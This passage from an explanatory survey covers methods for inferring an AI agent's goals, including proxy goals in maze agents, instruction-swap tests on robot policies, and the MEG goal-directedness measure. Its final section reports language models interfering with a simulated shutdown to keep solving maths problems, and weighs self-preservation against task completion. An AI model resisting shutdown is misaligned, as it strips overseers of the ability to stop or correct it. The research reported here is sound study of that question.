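| Intended goal, ordinary levels | Intended goal, distinguishing levels | Proxy goal, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
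|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | It pursues the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | It pursues the proxy |
| High | Low | Low | It lost its skill, or wants something nobody measured |
| Low | Low | Low | It never learned the task |

Agents trained by the standard method on too few distinguishing levels matched the second row. The check on ordinary levels also revealed a gap in skill. Agents trained only with ten keys and three chests were the one group that did not do well on levels with three keys and ten chests.

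The proxy return needs its own baseline, for the same reason as the coin. A mouse moving at random will sometimes step into the corner, so a return counts as high only if it exceeds what a randomly moving mouse would score in the same mazes.

Testing one altered level is also not enough. The researchers made 122 versions of a single maze by moving only the cheese, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed. Some agents found the cheese in one part of the maze but failed when it was elsewhere, and even the better training methods produced agents that failed at some cheese positions. An investigator who moved the cheese only once might have called such an agent a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker, depending on where the cheese was placed.

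### Wrong belief or different preference

An agent that earns a high proxy return isn't generally incompetent, but it may still be mistaken about the facts, like the visitor who thinks the locked door is open. To detect such a mistake, an investigator needs evidence of the agent's beliefs from a source other than the action in question.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such evidence from gpt-oss-20b, an openly available language model from OpenAI. In a nine-by-nine grid, the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. At each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. The study covers 200 trajectories and 3,194 decisions.

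The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They asked it direct questions about the grid, in separate queries, and they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact such as the model's position from its internal activations. They estimated its preferences from its choices, by fitting a value g to each state so that moves leading to higher-valued states were more probable. They then split the expected loss from each move into two parts:

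expected loss = R + I

R = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

I = E[max over a′ of g(a′)] − max over a′ of E[g(a′)]

Here a is the move the model made, a′ is any available move, g(a) is the value of the state a leads to, and E averages over the states the model might be in, according to its estimated belief. R is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not making the best move given that belief. I is the value of perfect state information, or how much the model could gain by learning the true state before moving.

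Suppose an agent in the corridor values the coin at 1 and believes with probability 0.8 that the coin is on the left. If the agent goes left, R is 0 and I is 0.2. If it goes right, R is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, I is still 0.2, and the expected loss is 0.8. Now suppose the agent is certain that the coin is on the left and goes left, but the coin is on the right. R and I are both 0, because the move was perfect given the agent's belief. A confident mistake does not increase R or I, so the investigator also has to compare the belief with the true state.

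The measurements can be used together to tell the explanations apart. If the belief is false and the move makes sense given that belief, the false belief probably explains the move. If the belief is correct and the agent's choices consistently favour states that don't help with the task, a different preference is the more likely explanation. In a third case, the belief is correct but the move conflicts with the preferences that the agent's other choices suggest.

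Okcu and colleagues found signs of this third case. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction anyway. Across all decisions, the average gap R was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. Wrong beliefs don't seem to explain the gap, because it was about as large in the 2,465 decisions where every probe gave the correct state (0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after). In the decisions for which the researchers had the model's reports, the model changed its preferred move 682 times while reasoning, but any of its six reported facts switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases.

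The estimate of preferences is the weak part. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves, so part of the measured gap may reflect a poor model of what the agent values. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two gaps aren't on exactly the same scale. They say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

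A rerun can provide stronger evidence if the investigator corrects the belief and changes nothing else. If someone tells the visitor that the room is locked and she turns back, she probably wanted the room. If she keeps walking, it becomes more likely that she wanted the lounge. For a language model, the correction could be one added sentence, but its wording needs care. Okcu and colleagues inserted into the model's reasoning a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The correction should therefore state the fact without recommending a move, and the investigator should compare its effect with that of a neutral sentence inserted at the same point.

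## Changing the instruction and watching whether behaviour follows

Moving the coin or the cheese changes what an agent sees. Many agents also receive an instruction, so an investigator can change the instruction and keep the scene the same. This helps resolve the second ambiguity, whether the agent is following an instruction or acting from habit. If the robot that picked up the red cup picks it up again when told to take the blue one, its first run wasn't evidence that it follows instructions.

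Most of the experiments use vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Three widely used ones are OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its improved version, π0.5. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket.

### Swap, blank and paraphrase

The full test has five steps:

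1. Choose a scene where the agent could do at least two tasks, and fix the starting state.
2. Give the usual instruction and check that the agent does the usual task.
3. Restore the starting state and give an instruction for another task. Record whether the agent does the new task, the old task or neither.
4. Restore the starting state and give an empty instruction.
5. Restore the starting state and give a paraphrase of the usual instruction.

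The runs in steps 2 and 3 form a contrastive pair. The empty instruction shows what the agent does by default, and the paraphrase shows whether its behaviour depends on particular wording. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a success test. A paraphrase changes the instruction's wording but keeps the success test, while a swap changes both.

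| New instruction | Empty instruction | Paraphrase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | Some default task, or nothing useful | Old task | The instruction steers the behaviour |
| Old task | Old task | Old task | The agent has a habit tied to the scene |
| New task | Some default task, or nothing useful | Failure | The agent responds to familiar wording |
| Neither | Old task | Old task | It lacks the skill for the new task, or the new words disrupt it |

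The paraphrase is misleading when used alone, because the first two rows have the same result in that column. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording instructions lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop among seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. But its success on one group of tasks hardly changed even with a blank instruction, so the small drop doesn't show that the model understood the new wording. When the researchers replaced the target, for example by asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same movements from a model when they typed a meaningless string of letters.

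An agent's failure on a paraphrased instruction is also hard to interpret. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models' success rates on one LIBERO suite fall from 97–99% with the standard instructions to 46–76% with paraphrases. Some of these failures may come after the model has understood the request. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) scores object choice separately from task success, and finds that when a synonym replaces a word, a model can still choose the right object but complete the task less often. The investigator must also check that the paraphrase means the same thing as the original. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), one language model wrote the paraphrases and a different one judged them, seeing only the original and the paraphrase.

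### Why a scene with one task is no test

In many robot datasets, each scene comes with a single instruction. An agent that follows the instruction and an agent that has memorised what to do in that scene then behave identically, so the expected information gain is 0 bits. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as a bound:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is what the cameras show. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known. I(ℓ; a | v) is the information the action carries about the instruction beyond what the scene provides. If every scene with a bottle comes with "pick up the bottle", H(ℓ | v) is 0 for those scenes, so I(ℓ; a | v) must be 0 too. A scene with ten equally common instructions leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so the action can carry up to 3.3 bits of information about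 the instruction.

Lian and colleagues trained one model on LIBERO with instructions and another with the instructions hidden. The table shows both models' success rates on LIBERO's four suites, or groups of tasks.

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Instructions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share a scene, and the model without instructions does about as well as if it picked one of the ten at random. High scores on the first three suites are therefore not evidence that a model follows instructions.

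Swapping the instruction breaks the pairing between scene and instruction only if the scene allows a second task. A table with several groceries on it does, even if every training instruction for that scene named the soup. If the soup is the only object and there is only one thing to do with it, there is no other feasible instruction to swap in. The same problem arises when infants see a hand reach for a lone toy, because the scene offers no alternative.

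Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped instructions while keeping the starting states fixed. In the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT did the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes. When given gibberish or no instruction in that suite, it carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove. In the Object suite, it did the new task in at most 1% of episodes and the old one in at least 97%. A single version trained on all four suites showed the same split, so any claim that this model follows or ignores instructions needs to specify the scene.

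In the Object suite, π0.5 did the new task in 28% of episodes, the old task in 30% and neither in 42%. Some of the 42% may be episodes where unfamiliar input disrupted π0.5 and it never attempted the new task, since unreadable instructions alone reduced its success at the old task to between 62% and 72%. This weakens the 42% as evidence against pure habit, which would normally lead an agent to finish the old task. A nonsense instruction is a useful control whenever an agent often does neither task.

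The training data alone do not show which cue an agent will use. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image for the Goal suite, with a different colour for each task. The square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar think the model did not need to learn the square because it could already fit the data using the instruction.

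### LIBERO-CF

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed version of the test, a benchmark called LIBERO-CF that is built from LIBERO's scenes. Its 50 tasks give the models feasible instructions that they had rarely or never received in those scenes during their final training. The tasks fall into four suites, which cover objects that used to be part of the background, different objects in general, longer sequences with new targets, and objects absent from that training. Each model made 50 attempts at each task.

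The researchers also ran the standard LIBERO tasks without the instructions. The figures are success rates, averaged over the four suites of each benchmark.

| Model | Standard task, usual instruction | Standard task, no instruction | Changed instruction: does the new task | Changed instruction: does the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
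| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed the changed instruction, and in more than three quarters of attempts it completed the task it had learned for that scene instead. π0.5 did better but still completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one. A fourth model, X-VLA, was an exception on the longer sequences, where it completed the new task in 47.6% of attempts and the old one in 9.1%.

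π0's results show why removing the instruction cannot replace swapping it. When the instruction was changed, π0 did the old task far more often than the new one, yet its success still fell from 94.2% to 18.5% when the instruction was removed. An empty instruction is itself unfamiliar input, and it can disrupt a model's behaviour whether or not the model normally follows instructions. Using a vague command instead doesn't solve this. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0 averaged about 26% on LIBERO when every instruction was a generic phrase such as "do something".

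### Failure to follow or failure to perform

A robot that doesn't complete a new task may have ignored the instruction or tried to follow it and failed to carry it out. Fang and colleagues therefore also measured grounding, meaning whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. Under changed instructions, π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts and completed the task in 13.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT the figures were 4.7% and 0.4%, so most of its failures occurred before grasping or placing the object could be a problem.

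Touching the newly named object does not prove that a robot is following the new instruction, because its gripper can brush against one object on its way to another. In one suite, π0 touched the new object in 70.9% of attempts and the old one in 37.1%, so it touched both in at least 8% of attempts. As with the agent that ran into the coin by accident, an investigator needs a baseline, which here is how often the gripper touches the new object when the instruction asks for the old one.

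In a follow-up, the researchers kept the changed instructions from the suite about background objects but removed the object that the old task used.

| Model | Named object touched, old object present | Named object touched, old object removed | Success, old object present | Success, old object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
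| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Both conditions required the same movements, so the rise in average success from 20% to 40% suggests that the models had some skill they weren't using. Those 20 points are failures to follow the instruction. The other 60% of attempts failed even without the competing object. In 24.4% of all attempts, the gripper touched the named object but didn't finish the task, which looks like a failure to perform. In the other 35.6%, it never touched the object.

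This division is approximate and could be wrong in either direction. With the old object gone, an arm may go to the named object because little else is left to grasp, so some of the improvement may not come from following the instruction. A second swap in the reduced scene would check for this. A habit can also persist after its object is removed. When Zhou and colleagues took the salad dressing away, the arm still made a grasping movement where the bottle usually stood, so some of the 35.6% may be habit too.

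Recording what the robot tried to do on each attempt shows its goal more clearly. Fang and colleagues did this with a real robot arm. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each of two other tasks, then ran ten attempts for each instruction.

| New instruction | Attempted the old task | Attempted the new task | Completed the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
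| Pick up the cup on the left | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Pick up the cup on the right | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Put the apple on the tray | 8 | 2 | 2 |

For the first two instructions, the robot faced three identical cups and usually took the middle one, as in training. It never failed to pick up the middle cup in these attempts, so clumsiness does not explain these results. With the basket, the robot attempted the right task every time but usually failed, which points to a lack of skill. For the last row, the training task was to put the apple on the tray and then the banana. In eight attempts, the robot went on to the banana although nobody had asked for it. The apple and basket tasks each had a success rate of two out of ten, so that measure alone would have made them look equally difficult.

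### Following the instruction to the wrong place

An agent can also respond to a changed instruction without looking for the object it names. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to where the target of the scene's old task had been, a behaviour the researchers call a scene shortcut. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and in most episodes π0.5, went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now elsewhere. In this instruction shortcut, the new instruction changes the behaviour by selecting a remembered location.

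To separate the two kinds of following, the investigator has to change the instruction and move the named object away from its training position, much as Woodward swapped the toys. If the object stays where it was in training, "go to that object" and "go to the place associated with those words" predict the same movement. Objects in the Goal suite hardly move between episodes, which limits what the 97% there shows.

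When the researchers moved the requested object and kept the instruction, five of the six models closed the gripper almost only at the old location. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, or 29 on a stricter count. The researchers then blocked, one at a time, two internal routes from the instruction to the movement. The stricter count fell from 29 to 0 when they blocked the route through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. The model was using the object's current position, but the direct route often pulled the arm back to the old one.

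### Counterfactual action guidance

The difference between an agent's behaviour with and without an instruction can also serve as a correction. Fang and colleagues call their version counterfactual action guidance. Before each movement, the program computes one action with the instruction and one from the images alone, then combines them:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

a_cond is the action computed with the instruction, a_uncond is the action computed without it, and the difference between them estimates what the instruction contributes. The number ω sets how strongly that contribution counts. With ω = 1 the formula returns the model's ordinary action, and a larger value exaggerates the effect of the instruction.

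Suppose the old target is on the left and the new one is on the right. From the images alone, the model would move its gripper 4 cm to the left. With the instruction, it would move 2 cm to the left, so the instruction shifts the movement 2 cm to the right. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5, the value used for π0 and π0.5, gives −4 + 1.5 × 2 = −1, or 1 cm to the left. With ω = 3, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, the gripper moves 2 cm to the right.

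The action without an instruction can come from the same model with a blank instruction, which needs no further training, or from a separate model trained only on images and actions. On LIBERO-CF, guidance with the blank instruction raised π0.5's success at new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and guidance with the separate model raised it to 21.7%. The gains were smaller for π0, from 9.6% to 10.4% with the separate model, and for OpenVLA-OFT, from 0.4% to 2.1%. OpenVLA-OFT's rate of completing the old task fell much further, from 78.6% to 41.0%, so weakening the habit mostly produced attempts that completed neither task. Fang and colleagues say that guidance can't create a skill the model lacks, and too large an ω makes the movements less accurate. On the real robot, guidance with the separate model raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

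Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that removing the whole instruction removes both the search for the named object and the memory of where it used to be, so a larger ω strengthens both. Their alternative strengthens the search and suppresses the memory. In a test with moved objects, it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Relabelling, which attaches new instructions to existing trajectories, addresses the same problem during training.

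### Why the agent obeys

If a robot does each new task, finds the object wherever it is placed and understands paraphrases, the investigator can conclude that the instruction steers its behaviour. But the investigator can't tell from these tests whether the robot is trying to do what the user wants or obeys because obedience earned reward in training, since both would produce the same responses.

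To tell whether an agent is pursuing what the user wants or the reward, the investigator needs a case where following the literal instruction serves only one of those goals. For example, if training rewarded only the literal task, the user might ask for the cup on the left while plainly meaning the one on the right. An agent pursuing what the user wants should take the right-hand cup or ask, while an agent pursuing the reward should take the left-hand one. Even then, an agent that takes the left-hand cup may have misunderstood what the user meant.

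An instruction can also change what an agent believes. "Take the blue cup, the red one is cracked" contains a command and a fact, and an agent that doesn't aim to follow commands might still avoid a cracked cup. Similarly, when a model begins to comply after researchers clarify a shutdown instruction, the new wording may have corrected a misunderstanding or made the command more forceful. An investigator can test the two parts separately by giving only the fact in one run and only the command in another.

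## Disturbing the run in ways that should not matter

A perturbation should leave the agent pursuing the same goal, unlike a change of instruction, which should alter its behaviour. In an invariance test, the investigator changes an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the table, and the agent should behave as before. In an obstacle test, the investigator blocks the usual route, and the agent should find another route to the same place.

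| Change | What an agent with the supposed goal should do | What a failure may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Reach the same end by a new route | A memorised series of movements |
| Random seed | Reach the same end in nearly every run | Luck in the original run |
| Camera viewpoint or lighting | Behave as before | Reliance on how the training images looked |
| Wording of the instruction | Behave as before | Reliance on familiar phrases |
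| Irrelevant objects or text | Behave as before | Distraction, or reliance on an unintended cue |
| Blocked path | Make a detour to the same end | A habit tied to the route, or poor planning |
| A push in the middle of the run | Recover and head for the same end | A fixed routine, or lost information |

Suppose the coin-collecting agent may be heading for the coin (probability 0.4), heading for the end of the level (0.3) or playing back a fixed series of moves (0.3). The coin is at the end, as usual, and the investigator pushes the agent back a few steps. An agent heading for the coin or the end still gets there with probability 0.9, while an agent playing back fixed moves does so with probability 0.1. If the agent reaches the end, the probability that it is playing back fixed moves falls from 0.3 to about 0.05. The coin remains four-thirds as probable a goal as the end, however many times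 the investigator repeats the push.

Persistence is therefore evidence that the agent is pursuing some goal, but it doesn't show which one. An agent can pursue a proxy very persistently, as the CoinRun agents and the agent that followed the wrong partner did.

Failure to recover from the push is ambiguous too. It normally raises the probability of the fixed series to 0.79. But suppose the agent jumps so badly that it would recover only 20% of the time even if it wanted the coin or the end. Then the same failure leaves that probability at 0.33, close to where it started.

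### A wall in the way

Hernik and Southgate tested whether an obstacle could supply the evidence that infants lack when an actor approaches a lone object. Sixteen nine-month-olds watched an animated block travel around a wall to a single object. The wall's width varied across trials, and the length of the detour varied with it. Then the object moved to the other side of the screen and a new object took its place.

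These infants looked for an average of 10.76 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.38 seconds when it went to the old one, and 12 of the 16 looked longer at the new one. The control group, which saw the same detours without a wall, showed no such difference. To check whether the wall mattered only because it was a second thing the block could have approached, the researchers showed another 16 infants the same movements with a wall too short to require a detour. Those infants looked for 7.55 seconds at the new goal and 9.72 seconds at the old one, a difference that could be due to chance.

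The three groups saw the same movements, so the important difference was whether the wall explained them. A block trying to reach the object would take a wider detour around a wider wall, while a block merely following a curved path would not need to match its curve to the wall. The groups were small, though. The detours also could not show whether the block was pursuing the object or just heading for that side, because the object stayed on the same side throughout the first phase. The infants probably resolved this ambiguity using their prior expectation that agents pursue objects.

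### Pushing the agent and moving the reward

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* describes an experiment in which agents are pushed sideways in the middle of a run. An agent sees a tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor, then walks to a junction where the reward is on the left after grass and on the right after sand. It can see only one square around itself, so the tile is out of view by the time it reaches the junction. The researchers compared an agent with internal memory and one without, pushing each across to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor.

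| Probability of reaching the correct end | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent without memory had been walking along the left wall after grass and the right wall after sand, so it could tell from its position which way to turn. The push erased that information. An investigator who knew only the results might conclude that this agent wanted to follow the nearest wall, when it may have wanted the reward but no longer known where the reward was. The push was a relevant change for this agent because it altered what the agent could know as well as where it stood.

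Another experiment from the same report moved the reward around a square room. One agent had trained with rewards anywhere in the room, and the other only with rewards in the southern quadrant. In a test with rewards in the south, the agents collected 98.8% and 96.5% of them, respectively. When the reward moved between quadrants, the broadly trained agent still collected at least 98.5% in every quadrant. The other collected 98.6% in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

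Averaging over the four quadrants would give the second agent a score of about 61% and hide the pattern, so the researchers recommend dividing the possible situations into groups and testing each group. But they recorded only whether the agent collected the reward. An investigator would also need to record where the agent went when it failed, to distinguish an agent that can't find its way north from one that prefers the south.

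### What breaks robot policies

Fei and colleagues disturbed ten robot policies in seven ways. The table shows all of them except rewording the instruction. The averages are drops in percentage points from each policy's normal success rate, and the other columns are success rates after the change. The last column is for a newer policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) that computes movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed coordinates.

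| Change | Average drop, ten policies | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Newer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% | 66.0% |
| Image noise | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% | 82.1% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% | 98.3% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% | 93.3% |

Moving the camera does not change whether a bottle should go into a basket, so the large drops in success probably reflect lost skill more than a different goal. Success also depends heavily on which cameras the policy has. After the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 16.8% of attempts, compared with 59.7% for the standard version. With the main camera completely blacked out, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%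 of attempts.

The layout results are more informative about goals. Adding irrelevant objects did little harm to several policies' performance, but moving the target did a lot. Zhou and colleagues moved the target by measured distances and found that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. They also replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup.

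That last result shows that persistence can be evidence against the supposed goal. A robot whose goal is to get the salad dressing should stop or search when the bottle is gone, so carrying on suggests a habit. Any invariance test, including a paraphrase test, therefore needs a companion test with a change that should matter.

Newer policies withstand these disturbances better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 96.75% of standard LIBERO attempts and, with no further training, in 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions. A policy that follows a robust habit rather than pursuing a goal could get the same scores.

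### Edits in the middle of a web task

An investigator can push an agent in a small maze and see which of two ends it reaches, but agents that browse the web are harder to test this way. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to browse live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

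To study this error, the researchers wanted pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent made it. They took runs where the agent had chosen a valid first action, deleted that action from the list and ran the agent again. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the original and edited runs chose the same action in 28.1% of pairs, and about half of the words on either page appeared on both. After that, a difference between the two runs could come from the deleted action or from the different pages the agent had since seen.

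Deleting an action blocks a path, and investigators use obstacle tests to look for detours, so diverging runs are not in themselves a failure when the aim is to identify a goal. The investigator has to compare the outcomes the runs reach, over many repetitions. Only the first action after the edit can be attributed to the edit alone, and only if chance is controlled for.

The agent's record of its past actions can also cancel the effect of an edit. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier in the run. When the researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the action list in those steps, the agent's choice stayed the same because it could copy the element from that record. An investigator who edits the page may therefore have to edit the record as well.

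### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Counting recoveries gives only a rough idea of how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed at an end. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number for it, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict the agent by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random:

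MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))]

π is the agent's policy, and U is the utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome as a reward function does. The agent takes action a in state s, choosing from n available actions. π_β is a model agent that pursues U with reliability β, much like the nearly rational planner of Baker and colleagues, and is otherwise as random as possible. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E averages over its runs.

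Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting model agent does the same, so its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it both score the maximum, 0.69, because they are equally predictable and β can be negative.

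More than one goal can have a high MEG score. Suppose the cheese always sits on a dish and the mouse always goes there. MEG is 0.69 for both the cheese and the dish. If the investigator then places the cheese and the dish independently and the mouse keeps going to the dish, the score stays at 0.69 for the dish and falls to 0 for the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions of this kind might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave the question to future work.

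One of their experiments shows that the goal that best fits an agent's behaviour can differ from the one that produced it. In a grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, they widened the target from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each target. The policy's MEG for the true reward fell as the target widened, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. When they had a program search for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

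MEG doesn't resolve the ambiguity between end and means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. If a cook can affect the dish only through the eggs, the cook will score at least as high for the eggs as for the dish.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

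*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a grid with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese behaves just like one wandering about. Goals also come in endless degrees of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or an end to its hunger. And MEG treats the agent as the only decision-maker. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, rather than a property of the system.

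The score depends on choices the investigator makes. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides, and that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable. On this reading, the grid without cheese is less of a problem, because it offers no evidence either way and a score of 0 is therefore correct. An experimenter can script the second mouse's moves in a test, but nobody can script the other agents' moves once an agent is in use among them.

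The choice of variables doesn't make the result arbitrary, however. Once the investigator has fixed the candidate goals and the environments, the predictions can still turn out to be wrong, as those of "the mouse wants the cheese" do when the dish moves. An investigator can also answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions by experiment, such as whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one. They accept that measures like MEG may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Researchers who claim that a mouse wants cheese would then need to say which replacements, delays and rival foods their tests covered.

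## A worked case: does a model resist shutdown to survive or to finish its task?

A claim that a language model wants to survive needs the same testing as a claim that a mouse wants cheese. The question arose when Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) gives the organisation's fullest results. Each model worked through maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, a message said that the machine would shut down once the model asked for the next problem. Some models then interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the maths.

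At least four explanations fit that behaviour:

- Self-preservation: the model wants to keep running for its own sake.
- Finishing the task: the model wants to solve the problems, and a shutdown would prevent it.
- Unclear priority: the model wants to follow its instructions but cannot tell whether the maths or the shutdown comes first.
- Playing along: the model takes the shutdown message for part of a puzzle and tries to solve it.

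Staying on is the goal itself if the model wants to survive, but only a means if it wants to finish the problems.

### Five conditions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a July 2025 post by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, reports results from five conditions with 1,000 runs each. The table compares the results with what each explanation predicts. The predictions for self-preservation and finishing the task assume a motive strong enough to override instructions.

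| Condition | Self-preservation | Finishing the task | Unclear priority | Playing along | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Resists | Resists | May resist | Resists | 7% |
| Warning in advance, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | Resists | Resists | May resist | May resist | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | Resists | Resists | Complies | May resist | 100% |
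| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | Resists | Resists | Complies | May resist | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | Complies | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate doesn't rule out any of the four explanations, since all of them allow for resistance when nobody has told the model what to do about a shutdown. The team counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's very next action was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown, so a run could fail this test without sabotage. In many of the other 93% of runs, Gemini submitted its answers early or saved its work.

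The warning raised compliance by 77 percentage points, which counts against any motive that overrides instructions, whether survival or finishing the task. In the runs where it didn't comply at once, Gemini always cited the need to complete the task or avoid losing progress in its written reasoning. This favours finishing the task over survival as the motive, although a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its behaviour.

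Compliance reached 100% when the instructions gave the shutdown priority. A model determined to finish the maths at any cost would have carried on, so this result weakens that explanation and supports the view that the earlier instructions left the priority unclear. However, the new instructions also told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from correcting that false belief.

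Threatening to wipe and replace Gemini should have revealed any strong wish to survive. But a weak wish could have gone undetected, because the team added the threat only to its clearest instructions, which already produced full compliance without it. Adding it to the condition with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test. Palisade added a similar warning to less clear instructions, telling models that they would never run again, and resistance rose in every model it tested. However, Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the scenario as fiction, so the rise isn't good evidence of a wish to survive.

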